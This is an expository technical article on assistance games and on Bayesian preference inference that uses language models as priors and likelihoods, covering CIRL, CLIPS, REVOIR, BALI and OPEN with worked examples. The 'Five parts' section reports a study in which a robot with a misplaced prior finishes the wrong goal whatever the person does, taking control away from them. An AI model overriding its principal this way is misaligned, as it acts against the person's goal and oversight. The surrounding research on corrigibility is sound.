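# Language models as priors and likelihoods in explicit preference inference

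## Assistance games and the places a language model can fill

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another. A person and an assistant act in the same setting, and the person's preferences determine the score of both, but only the person knows them. To do well, the assistant must work out what the person wants from what the person says and does, and act sensibly while it is still unsure. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and the model is also known by the paper's title.

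Researchers first applied assistance games to small simulated worlds, where they could list every preference the person might have. Several recent systems instead use a pretrained language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to supply guesses about the person, probabilities for those guesses, or both. A separate, ordinary program, called the explicit layer, stores the probabilities, updates them as evidence comes in, and uses them to choose questions and actions.

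### The game

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer their reward, a numerical score that the behaviour is meant to maximise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with building an assistant directly on this method. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Second, the method assumes that people act as if no robot were learning from them, which rules out teaching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee will explain the steps and point out the spare supplies, even though this is slower than just making a cup.

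The game that they proposed is a tuple, ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. A grocery assistant buying ingredients for a cake, the running example of Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, makes the symbols concrete:

- S is the set of states of the world, such as what is in the basket.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. The shopper can make remarks and answer questions; the assistant can search the shop, add items, ask something or check out.
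- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible preferences, and θ is the one this shopper has. R is the reward, which depends on θ and is the same number for both players.
- P₀ is a probability distribution over starting states and preferences.
- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀. Both the shopper and the assistant know P₀, but only the shopper sees θ. They then act, each observing the other's actions.

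The shared reward gives the shopper a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, though no rule of the game requires either. A small example from the 2016 paper shows this. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and can make two items in total. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them about 4 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, anyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 makes one of each.

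Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the assistant's probabilities over Θ. The assistant can therefore discard the rest of the history without making worse decisions, as long as it updates those probabilities correctly. This is the theoretical case for an explicit layer that lists possible preferences and their probabilities.

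### One remark, worked through

The probabilities that the assistant gives to each preference before the evidence at hand are its prior. The likelihood is the probability of what the person said or did, supposing a given preference. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence:

P(θ | evidence) = P(evidence | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(evidence | θ′) × P(θ′)

The sum runs over every preference θ′ in the hypothesis set, which holds the preferences that the assistant considers at all.

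Suppose the grocery assistant starts with a prior of 0.2 that the shopper is dairy-free. The shopper then says "nothing that upsets my stomach". A shopper who is dairy-free would say this with probability 0.3, and a shopper who is not would say it with probability 0.05. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for dairy-free and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the alternative. The posterior for dairy-free is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6.

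An error in any input can make the posterior wrong. With a prior of 0.02, the same remark would raise the probability only to about 0.11. With the original prior, but a probability of 0.15 that other shoppers make such remarks, the posterior would be 0.33. If the trouble is really gluten, which is not in the hypothesis set, no remark can raise its probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by a prior of zero. The assistant will keep dividing its belief between two wrong answers. Statisticians call the assistant's model misspecified when it omits the person's true preference or has the wrong likelihood.

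### Formulas for choices and questions

The 0.3 and the 0.05 came from nowhere in particular. When the evidence is a choice among options, a standard formula supplies the likelihood. It treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better options are more probable, in proportion to the exponential of their value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing option c from a set C, given a reward r, in essentially this form:

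P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

The number β measures how reliably the person picks well. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect choice. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice:

P(a over b) = exp(β r(a)) / (exp(β r(a)) + exp(β r(b)))

A shopper who values oat milk one point more than cow's milk picks oat milk 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

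Jeon and co-authors showed that many kinds of behaviour fit this model once the options are specified correctly. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over letting it carry on, so the robot can treat the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. But what the person could have done instead is often a guess, and a wrong guess distorts the inference. The value of β also matters. In a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot learned best from a teaching human when it expected moderately noisy behaviour. A robot that expects pure noise learns nothing, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the Boltzmann form is only one plausible model of noisy choice. Marketing researchers often use another, in which people maximise a randomly disturbed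 value.

For questions, the usual measure is expected information gain, the average fall in uncertainty about the person's preferences that a question is predicted to bring. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is largest when all the possibilities are equally probable. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give two equivalent forms for a question x with answer y:

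EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E[H[p(θ | y, x)]] = H[p(y | x)] − E[H[p(y | θ, x)]]

The second form is often easier to compute. It is the current unpredictability of the answer minus the unpredictability that would remain if the assistant already knew θ. If the probability that the user is dairy-free is 0.6, the entropy of θ is 0.97 bits. A truthful answer to "Do you avoid dairy?" removes all of it. The answer to "Paper bag or plastic?" may be completely unpredictable without reducing the entropy of θ at all.

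### Five parts of the structure

An assistance game in the full sense has five parts, and a system can keep some of them while losing others.

1. The person's preferences determine the assistant's score, and the assistant does not know them.
2. The assistant's prior gives the true preference some probability.
3. A model of the person links behaviour to preference, so that remarks, choices and corrections count as evidence.
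4. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule from one joint distribution, a single consistent assignment of probability to every pairing of a preference with a piece of evidence.
5. The assistant chooses between asking, acting and deferring by their expected value under those beliefs. Deferring means letting the person decide whether an action goes ahead, including by switching the assistant off.

The last part is choosing an action based on the assistant's beliefs. Suppose butter is worth 10 points to a shopper who eats dairy and −10 to one who does not, while a dairy-free margarine is worth 5 to either. Before the remark about stomachs, the probability that the shopper eats dairy is 0.8, so butter has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 and the assistant should buy it. Afterwards the probability is 0.4, so butter is worth −2 and the assistant should buy margarine. A truthful answer about dairy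 would let the assistant buy the right item each time, for an expected 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so the question is worth asking if the bother to the shopper is less than 2 points. If the shop has run out of butter, the question still yields 0.97 bits but is worth nothing, because the assistant will buy margarine whatever the answer. A question can therefore have high expected information gain and no expected value when the uncertainty it resolves does not affect the decision. The same reasoning applies to deferring. An assistant certain of θ gains no information by letting the shopper veto the basket. This observation is the starting point of the off-switch game, an argument that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

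"Some probability" in the second part is a weak condition that does not protect the person by itself. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two block shapes. At one stage, adding a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape the person wants, while side and top are equally good for the other shape. A robot that assumes the person is simply building, not signalling, therefore treats a side move as only twice as probable under the right shape as under the wrong one. If it began with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, doubling the odds is not enough, and it finishes the wrong shape whichever move the person makes. It helps if the robot expects people to choose moves partly for what they communicate, but modelling the person as more rational does not help. A badly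 placed prior and a naive model of the person can therefore together take control away from someone even when their true goal is in the hypothesis set.

The original game also assumes that both players know the prior. A person can teach the assistant efficiently only by anticipating what it will conclude, but shoppers don't know what probabilities a language model assigns to the diets they might follow.

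### Why hand-written priors held early systems back

In the 2016 experiments, the prior was uniform over the weights of 3 or 10 features of a grid map. Later work stayed close to that scale. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe most earlier games as having around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their own assistant helps build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. To handle this many, they drew goals from a dataset of existing houses and trained a neural network to predict what the human would do. This avoids writing goals by hand, but it requires existing examples, and every goal is still a grid of blocks.

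A shopper's wishes have no such common format. Before the conversation began, somebody would have to list everything that might matter, such as dairy, gluten, price, brand and a guest's dislike of coconut, and then put a number on each. Even when the quantities are already fixed, the numbers are hard to choose. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a study of statistical regression, describes the usual dilemma, in which default priors are either so broad that they contribute almost nothing or so narrow that they bias the result in ways that are hard to check. Ma and colleagues object to fixing the list in advance, since people revise their goals as they talk.

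Long lists of possible preferences also require more computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the preference may change from round to round. Over many rounds, the algorithms earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt. "Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences, so the guarantee helps little when those include everything a person might say they want.

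Given the remark about stomachs, a language model can propose lactose, gluten and spicy food without anyone having listed them, and it has been trained on enough text about people to have some basis for ranking them. The explicit layer then needs numerical probabilities for these possibilities.

### Getting probabilities out of a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The most direct way to compute the likelihood of the shopper's remark is to put "the shopper is dairy-free" in the prompt and multiply the probabilities of the remark's successive tokens. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, avoid this method because the scores are often sensitive to typing errors and text length. Length should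 affect priors more than likelihoods, because computing a prior this way means scoring guesses that differ in wording. For likelihoods, the same remark is scored under each guess, so its length largely cancels.

The score a language model gives an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five open models' answers to factual questions fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token score, adjusted for length, rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The order of the answers also changed, with the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one rising from 57% to 76%. This matters because Bayes' rule cancels a factor common to all the guesses, but not one that differs between them. The study tested facts rather than preferences, but an explicit layer that reads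 token scores uses the same kind of score.

A system can avoid token scores by asking the language model for the person's goal many times and counting the answers. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this for a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. Each goal's share of the answers is its starting weight, and Bayesian updates based on the joystick movements then revise these weights. Counting requires deciding when two phrasings describe the same goal, and it can miss rare preferences. A preference with a true probability of 0.02 will be absent from 50 independent samples about 36% of the time, and its starting weight will then be zero. Actual samples may be less varied than this calculation assumes. Choudhury and colleagues found that their models' guesses were heavily concentrated on a few possibilities, even with careful prompting and settings meant to increase variety.

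The model can also state a probability directly. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 model configurations for the probability of everyday statements before and after one new sentence. On average, every configuration moved in the correct direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The dataset records only the correct direction, so it can't show whether these shifts were large enough. Stated probabilities also tend to cluster at the extremes, and a prior of 100% can't rise in response to supporting evidence. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one cut the share of extreme answers by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points, though in some configurations the estimates then moved less in response to the new sentence. In 13 of the 15 configurations, introducing the same sentence with "Someone said that" weakened its effect, which may be reasonable for hearsay but is awkward for a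 system whose only evidence is what people say.

Language models are worse at giving ranges than at getting the direction of an update right. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* cites a test by Hobor and colleagues of eleven models, whose 95% intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. More reasoning does not seem to fix this. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of six leading models, whose priors were often inaccurate and overconfident, largely regardless of reasoning effort.

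Pairwise judgments require the least from the model, which only has to choose which of two guesses fits the conversation better. Ma and colleagues run these comparisons as a tournament and give each guess a win rate. The win rates are not yet a posterior, because in a full tournament of four guesses without ties they add up to 2, and a guess that narrowly beats every rival gets the same win rate as one that beats them all easily. They are enough to rank the guesses, but expected-value calculations like the one about butter need posterior probabilities.

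### How this differs from prompting a model to be helpful

A developer could skip explicit inference and instruct the language model to find out what the user wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) does this with one prompt that has the model ask questions and another that has it predict the user's preferences from the transcript. Any uncertainty stays inside the model, so the developer has no stored probability to inspect or correct, and no rule determines when another question is worth the user's time. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) argue that language models struggle to quantify uncertainty and to ask informative questions, while classical methods for choosing questions need a well-defined set of features. They argue for combining the two because each compensates for the other's weakness. Laidlaw and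 colleagues attribute part of language models' weakness to training on human ratings of single replies, which discourages hedging and clarifying questions.

The best direct comparison comes from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who adapted the assistance game to conversation, with intents in plain language and a penalty for each message. In their system, REVOIR, a language model proposes intents, scores how well each fits the conversation, and simulates the user's replies. The explicit layer asks a question only if the expected value of asking exceeds that of acting at once. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR answered more accurately than the same language models did when prompted to reason and then either ask or answer. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort for one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, the prompted version asked very few questions, apparently using the extra reasoning to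 refine its answer. A variant of REVOIR that maximised information gain showed the butter problem in practice, coming close in accuracy but asking 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

On household cooking tasks, REVOIR with example users in its prompt satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR was the only method tested that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Since one language model did all the guessing and scoring inside REVOIR, most of its advantage over plain prompting probably comes from the explicit layer. However, the users were simulated. In the question-answering test, each was a language model told to answer as a person with a given intent. The researchers list trials with real people as a next step.

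## CLIPS: a language model scores instructions and a planner does the rest

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), a system that uses a language model much more narrowly than REVOIR does. Its developers list the possible goals in advance, and a planning program works out how someone would pursue each one. The language model only estimates how probable the person's words would be if the person meant to make a particular request.

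Many of the tests use Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze game on a grid. A person wants one of four coloured gems, and a robot helps. Each key opens one door of the same colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. After a few moves, the person gives one instruction, such as "Can you pass me the red key?", and the robot must infer which gem the person wants and how to help.

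### From a goal to a sentence

This is an assistance game in which the unknown preference consists of the person's goal and the cost they assign to each kind of action. Solving the game exactly means finding the best pair of strategies for the two players. This is intractable in general, and it may assume that people are more strategic than they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead fix a model of the person and have the robot plan around it. In this model, the person plans for both players at once and expects the robot to do its share, so neither has to reason about what the other thinks they think.

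The robot assumes that the person's moves and words come about as follows:

1. The person has a goal g. The prior is uniform, so each of the four gems starts at 0.25.
2. The person works out a joint plan π for reaching g, which covers the robot's moves as well as their own.
3. The person's moves are Boltzmann-rational, so a move that adds less to the cost of reaching the goal is more probable. The robot doesn't know how reliably the person plans, so it spreads its belief over 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32.
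4. To give an instruction, the person looks ahead in the plan, keeps the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and picks up to three of them at random. These steps form a command c, written in a formal planning language.
5. The person puts the command into words, u.

The language model supplies the probabilities for the last step. Its prompt holds 18 examples of commands paired with sentences, followed by the command under consideration, and the program reads off the probability of the sentence that the person actually said. Several commands could lie behind one sentence, so the likelihood adds them up:

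P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | π), summing over every command c that the plan could produce

The language model provides the first factor and the planner provides the second. The explicit layer multiplies the result by the probability of the person's moves and by the prior, then normalises to get the posterior.

### "The red key" when three keys are red

In one of the test mazes, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys. CLIPS inferred that the person wanted Key 2, to reach the yellow gem. The language model's scores could not have singled out that key, because the program removes the names of individual keys before scoring. All three keys give the same command, "hand over a red key", so the sentence gets the same probability for each.

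Some invented numbers show how the rest of the system tells the keys apart. Suppose the plan for the yellow gem requires one red key from the robot, and the plan for the blue gem requires a different red key. The red gem requires a red key and a blue key, and the green gem requires only a green key. The language model gives the sentence a probability of 0.02 if the command is for a red key, 0.001 if it is for a red key and a blue key, and 0.0002 if it is for a blue or green key alone. The red gem has three possible commands (the red key, the blue key, or both). If they are equally probable, the likelihood of the sentence given the red gem is (0.02 + 0.0002 + 0.001) / 3, or about 0.007. Suppose also that the person has been walking in a direction that fits a plan to get the yellow or green gem.

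| Gem | Likelihood of the words | Likelihood of the moves | Posterior from words | Posterior from moves | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.02 | 0.30 | 42% | 40% | 77% |
| Blue | 0.02 | 0.05 | 42% | 7% | 13% |
| Red | 0.007 | 0.10 | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| Green | 0.0002 | 0.30 | under 1% | 40% | 1% |

The words fit the yellow and blue gems equally well, and the moves fit the yellow and green gems equally well. Together they favour yellow, so the robot fetches Key 2, which the plan for the yellow gem uses.

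Summing over commands also helps with incomplete requests. The red gem remains a plausible goal here even though the person mentioned only one of the two keys it requires. In another test maze, the person asked for one red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both.

### Why the robot's own moves are not evidence

In CLIPS, the robot's past moves reflect its own guesses about the person, so it should not treat them as further evidence about the goal, even though the joint plan covers its actions as well as the person's. A 2023 predecessor, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues), used GPT-3 to score instructions for an onlooker watching a person and a robot. It was right to count the robot's moves as evidence, because the onlooker assumed that both players were following the same plan and could therefore learn about that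 plan from either one's moves.

Suppose the robot waits for three turns while it watches the person. Under the joint plan, the robot waits each turn with probability 0.9 if the person needs no help and 0.2 if the person needs a key. A robot that counted its own waiting as evidence would multiply the odds of "no help needed" by 4.5 every turn. Starting from even odds, after three turns it would be 99% sure that it had nothing to do and would have a reason to keep waiting, although the person had revealed nothing.

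The correction uses the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for a variable that someone has set rather than merely observed. Writing do(aᴿ) for the robot's moves cuts the link between those moves and the plan that supposedly caused them. The update then includes only the probability of the person's words and moves:

P(g, π | evidence, do(aᴿ)) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(u | π) × P(aᴴ | π), multiplying over all turns so far

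The robot still accounts for how its moves changed the maze, such as which doors are now open. The correction is easy in CLIPS because it removes one factor from a product. An assistant that asks a language model to judge someone's goal from a whole conversation, including the assistant's own suggestions, has no separate factor to remove.

### An action rule that gives no value to asking

For each possible move, CLIPS estimates the remaining cost under each goal and averages these costs, weighted by the posterior probability of each goal. It then picks the move with the lowest average. In one maze, the person asks the robot to unlock "the red door" when there are two. The blue gem is the most probable goal and Door 2 is the quickest way to it, but CLIPS unlocks Door 3 because it leads to both the blue gem and the green one. When the robot instead drew a goal at random from the posterior and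 pursued it, it unlocked Door 2 in 66% of cases, which risks leaving the green gem out of reach.

The averaging rule is a standard approximation called QMDP. It estimates each remaining cost as if the goal were known from the next step onwards, which makes it quick but means it gives no value to information. Suppose two gems are equally probable goals and need different keys. Reaching the goal costs 5 if the robot fetches the right key first and 15 if it fetches the wrong one, so fetching either key has an expected cost of 10. Asking costs 1, and waiting costs 0.6, as in the maze game. QMDP scores asking at 1 + 5 = 6 and waiting at 0.6 + 5 = 5.6, because it assumes that the goal will be known next turn either way. It therefore prefers to wait, even if the person will stand still and say nothing until the robot asks.

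The CLIPS robot could not ask questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to future work, which would require planning over how the robot's beliefs might change. A later university article, NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025), says CLIPS can ask for clarification, but the published system could only choose cautious actions. CLIPS has most of the structure of an assistance game, but it does not weigh acting against asking or deferring.

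### What the experiments measured

The researchers wrote 30 maze problems and 25 problems set in VirtualHome, a simulated household. Each VirtualHome scenario has 6 to 12 possible goals. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", so the robot has to infer that it should bring three of each.

For comparison, 100 people each looked at 15 of the maze problems, marked the gems they thought the person might want, and chose how the robot should help. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal. For the mazes, it also gives precision (the share of chosen actions that were right) and recall (the share of right actions that were chosen).

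| Method | True goal, mazes | Precision / recall of help, mazes | True goal, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Moves alone | 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.37 | not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | not tested |

A probability of 1 was not achievable, since some problems don't contain enough information to identify the goal. CLIPS also tended to be unsure where people were. Its judgments correlated at 0.93 with participants' average judgments about goals and at 0.96 with their average choices of help. The median participant's correlations with those averages were lower, at 0.85 and 0.87.

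Another comparison system used a language model to match the instruction to a command without considering the person's goal. Even when it carried out the command as efficiently as possible, its precision was 0.65 and its recall 0.54. Since CLIPS also used a language model to interpret the instruction, this suggests that most of CLIPS's advantage came from relating the words to plans.

How well the method that ignores words performs depends on when the robot stops updating its posterior. In the main experiment, the posterior stayed fixed once the person had spoken. When the robot instead kept updating as the person moved, that method's precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88, while CLIPS reached 1.00. So in these mazes, much of an instruction's value is that it lets the robot start helping sooner. The predecessor study found a similar pattern with 120 participants and 20 scenes. The instruction raised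 the model's initial probability for the true goal from 0.25 to 0.64, but by the end the probability was at least 0.98 with or without the instruction.

These tests barely examine misspecification. The participants judged animated scenes and never played alongside the robot. When the researchers measured how quickly the pair reached the goal, the "person" was a program that followed roughly the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The one maze in which CLIPS inferred the wrong goal shows what can happen when a person doesn't follow such a plan. The person's moves had been inefficient for the true goal, and QMDP confidently gave the wrong help. The rule that picks a goal at random did slightly better in this maze because it sometimes tried the right one.

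### GPT-4V and later models

The comparison with GPT-4V is now mainly of historical interest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a preview version from November 2023, gave it no worked examples, and showed it only the final frame of the animation that people had watched. It scored 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. Many of its errors came from misreading the image. It named keys that didn't exist and misjudged which gems lay behind which doors, although it reasoned sensibly about needing keys to open doors. We therefore can't tell how much of the low score was due to weak inference and how much to weak vision.

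By mid-2025 the gap had closed on a similar set of mazes. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared several models with their own Bayesian system, LIRAS. On 30 two-player mazes, the judgments of OpenAI's o3 correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.78 for LIRAS and 0.36 for GPT-4o. The judgments of two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.73, so there was little room to improve.

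LIRAS, the Bayesian system, still did clearly better than o3 on some other problems. When the instructions said that a key could open any number of doors, o3's correlation fell to 0.52, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS. In a task about inferring how much an astronaut valued different packages, o3 scored 0.33 and LIRAS 0.87, though o3 was slightly better at inferring which terrain the astronaut found hard to cross. The researchers also tested a version of LIRAS in which the language model received the full symbolic description of the maze but had to judge the probabilities itself. Its correlation on the two-player mazes was 0.53, so trouble reading images was not the only problem for that model, the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 is now an old model, and current ones may do better on all of these tasks.

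*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on building instructions that left out details. When the speaker expected listeners to fill the gaps from context, the models did so in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases, respectively. With a second speaker, who meant only what she literally said, they still filled the gaps in 79%, 92.4% and 70% of cases, even when feedback suggested that this was probably a mistake. CLIPS has no parameter for how literal a speaker is, but an explicit layer could infer one the way CLIPS infers β.

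Models also still have trouble with vision in ordinary rooms. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) tested how well 16 models that take sound and images handle spoken requests to household devices. The models did well when the speaker named the device but struggled when they had to identify it from a gesture or a sound, and they did clearly worse than people.

### Why the likelihood came from a base model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored sentences with curie, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, for the mazes and with davinci-002 for VirtualHome. Both are base models, trained to predict text but not trained further to follow instructions or please users. The researchers chose them over larger, more capable models because their probabilities were more diffuse. Further training can make a model overconfident and concentrate its probability on a few phrasings.

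A language model used as a likelihood has to cover the many ways people might ask for a key, whereas a chatbot needs only one good way. The ratios between a sentence's probabilities under different commands also have to be reasonable. If the model mistakenly makes a sentence 1,000 times as probable under one goal as under another, the person's moves can hardly correct the mistake. Even if every move favours the other goal by two to one, it takes ten moves to cancel the sentence's effect.

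A more diffuse likelihood is not always better, however. In the mazes, the researchers used text-davinci-002, a tuned model, for the comparison system that ignored goals, because it put more probability on the commands that seemed intuitively right. In VirtualHome, they imitated this effect by running davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens its probabilities. The sharpness of the likelihood was thus partly a design decision, much like the choice of β. It affects how far the assistant trusts words over actions, and Bayes' rule does not determine it.

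OpenAI had shut down curie by 4 January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the maze results exactly, though the researchers expected davinci-002 to give similar ones.

### Giving the language model more of the work

CLIPS considers every listed goal and every command that a plan could produce, which becomes impractical as the lists grow. Sampling helps somewhat. SIPS, the earlier goal-inference system that CLIPS builds on, can handle hundreds of goals by tracking a sample of hypotheses, according to Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*. But someone still has to supply the goals, describe the world in a planning language, and decide which actions are worth mentioning.

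In LIRAS, a language model does some of this preparation by reading a plain description of the situation and writing the rules and possible goals as code. A Bayesian planner then does the inference, again starting from a uniform prior. The code sometimes contains errors, so the program generates new versions until one runs, but this doesn't catch rules that run and are wrong. The description also has to state facts that people would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through buildings.

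Other systems use the language model to score actions as well as words. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), the language model's probabilities replace the planner's estimate of how likely someone with a given goal is to take each action. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also uses the language model to propose the hypotheses, and leaves only the Bayesian arithmetic to ordinary code. This avoids writing a planner for every new setting, but a language model may miss how far out of the way a move takes someone, which a planner can calculate. In a transcript from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model given a single move in a block-stacking problem assigned equal likelihoods to all the candidate goals, on the grounds that the move favoured none of them.

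BALI, a cooking robot, comes closest to filling the gap left by QMDP. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes recipes as the person cooks and rates how well actions fit them, and the robot can ask questions. In 967 simulated sessions, a small language model choosing actions by itself made about 13 mistaken steps per session, while BALI made 4.9 without questions. With an average of about two questions per session, BALI made 4.1 using a small model and 3.1 using a larger one. Questions affected its guesses more than its mistakes. Its first choice of recipe was right at 57.5% of time steps without questions, and with them at 75.2% using the small model and 78.9% using the larger one.

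BALI's rule for asking questions departs from the theory in two ways. It asks when its total uncertainty exceeds the penalty for interrupting, even if no available question would reduce that uncertainty. It also compares questions as if every answer were equally probable, regardless of the probabilities it assigns to the recipes. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to oatmeal and 10% to a chilled parfait, and people give the answer matching their dish, "warm" or "chilled", 80% of the time. The question's true expected information gain is about 0.1 bits. Treating the two answers as equally probable gives too much weight to "chilled", the less likely one, so the estimated gain is about −0.07 bits, which would mean that asking makes the robot less certain.

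## OPEN and Agentic-Priors: a language model sets a numerical prior over preference weights

CLIPS and BALI choose among separate goals, such as gems or recipes, but many preferences are matters of degree. A newspaper reader may like science a lot and sport a little, so an assistant that recommends articles has to learn how much each topic counts. The usual approach gives each feature a weight and scores an option by adding up the weights of the features it has. The unknown preference θ is then the list of weights. For each weight, the prior needs a mean, which is the best guess before any evidence, and a spread, which reflects how far off that guess might be.

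OPEN, which Handa and colleagues built to combine language models with classical methods for choosing questions, uses a language model to set the spread of the prior over preference weights. The spread determines how far each answer moves the estimate. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to set the prior's mean, which determines what an assistant recommends to someone who hasn't yet told it anything.

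### How OPEN builds its prior

OPEN recommends news articles. It begins by asking GPT-4 for ten topics that might affect what people choose to read, leaving out any on which the preference would be obvious. The topics in the study included politics and current affairs, sport, food and cooking, and arts and culture. GPT-4 also puts the topics in order, and the program converts each topic's position i into the spread of its weight:

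θᵢ = (1.2 − 0.12i) × a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The published formula leaves open whether i starts at 0 or 1. If it starts at 0, the scale falls from 1.2 for the top topic to 0.12 for the last. Starting at 1 would give the last topic a spread of zero, so no answer could change its weight.

The reasoning behind the formula is that people's weights probably vary more on features that matter more to their decisions. But the prompt asks for the topics in order of likely interest, which is different from how much people's interest varies. If nearly everyone finds health articles fairly interesting, that weight should have a positive mean and a small spread. Sport, which some people love and others skip, should have a large spread even if its average appeal is low.

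Because every mean is zero, OPEN initially gives each article in any pair a 50% chance of being preferred. GPT-4's ranking has an effect only once the questions begin.

Each question compares two imaginary articles, each with two topics. Ten topics make 45 possible articles and 990 possible pairs, and the program picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each answer, so this step needs only arithmetic, whereas BED-LLM needs a language model to predict the answers. GPT-4 then turns the chosen pair into an ordinary question with two made-up headlines.

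### One answer, worked through

OPEN represents the probability distribution over preference weights as a sample of imaginary people, called personas, each with a full set of weights. This technique is called a particle filter. In a small example with four personas and two topics, suppose GPT-4 ranks politics first, with a spread of 1.2, and arts sixth, with a spread of 0.6. Each persona's weight on each topic is one spread above or below zero, and each persona starts with a probability of 0.25. The program asks the reader to choose between a politics article and an arts article, and the reader picks politics.

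| Politics weight | Arts weight | Probability of picking politics | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The average politics weight rises from 0 to 0.60, and the average arts weight falls from 0 to −0.13. The answer was equally relevant to both topics, but the politics weight changed almost five times as much because its spread was twice as large.

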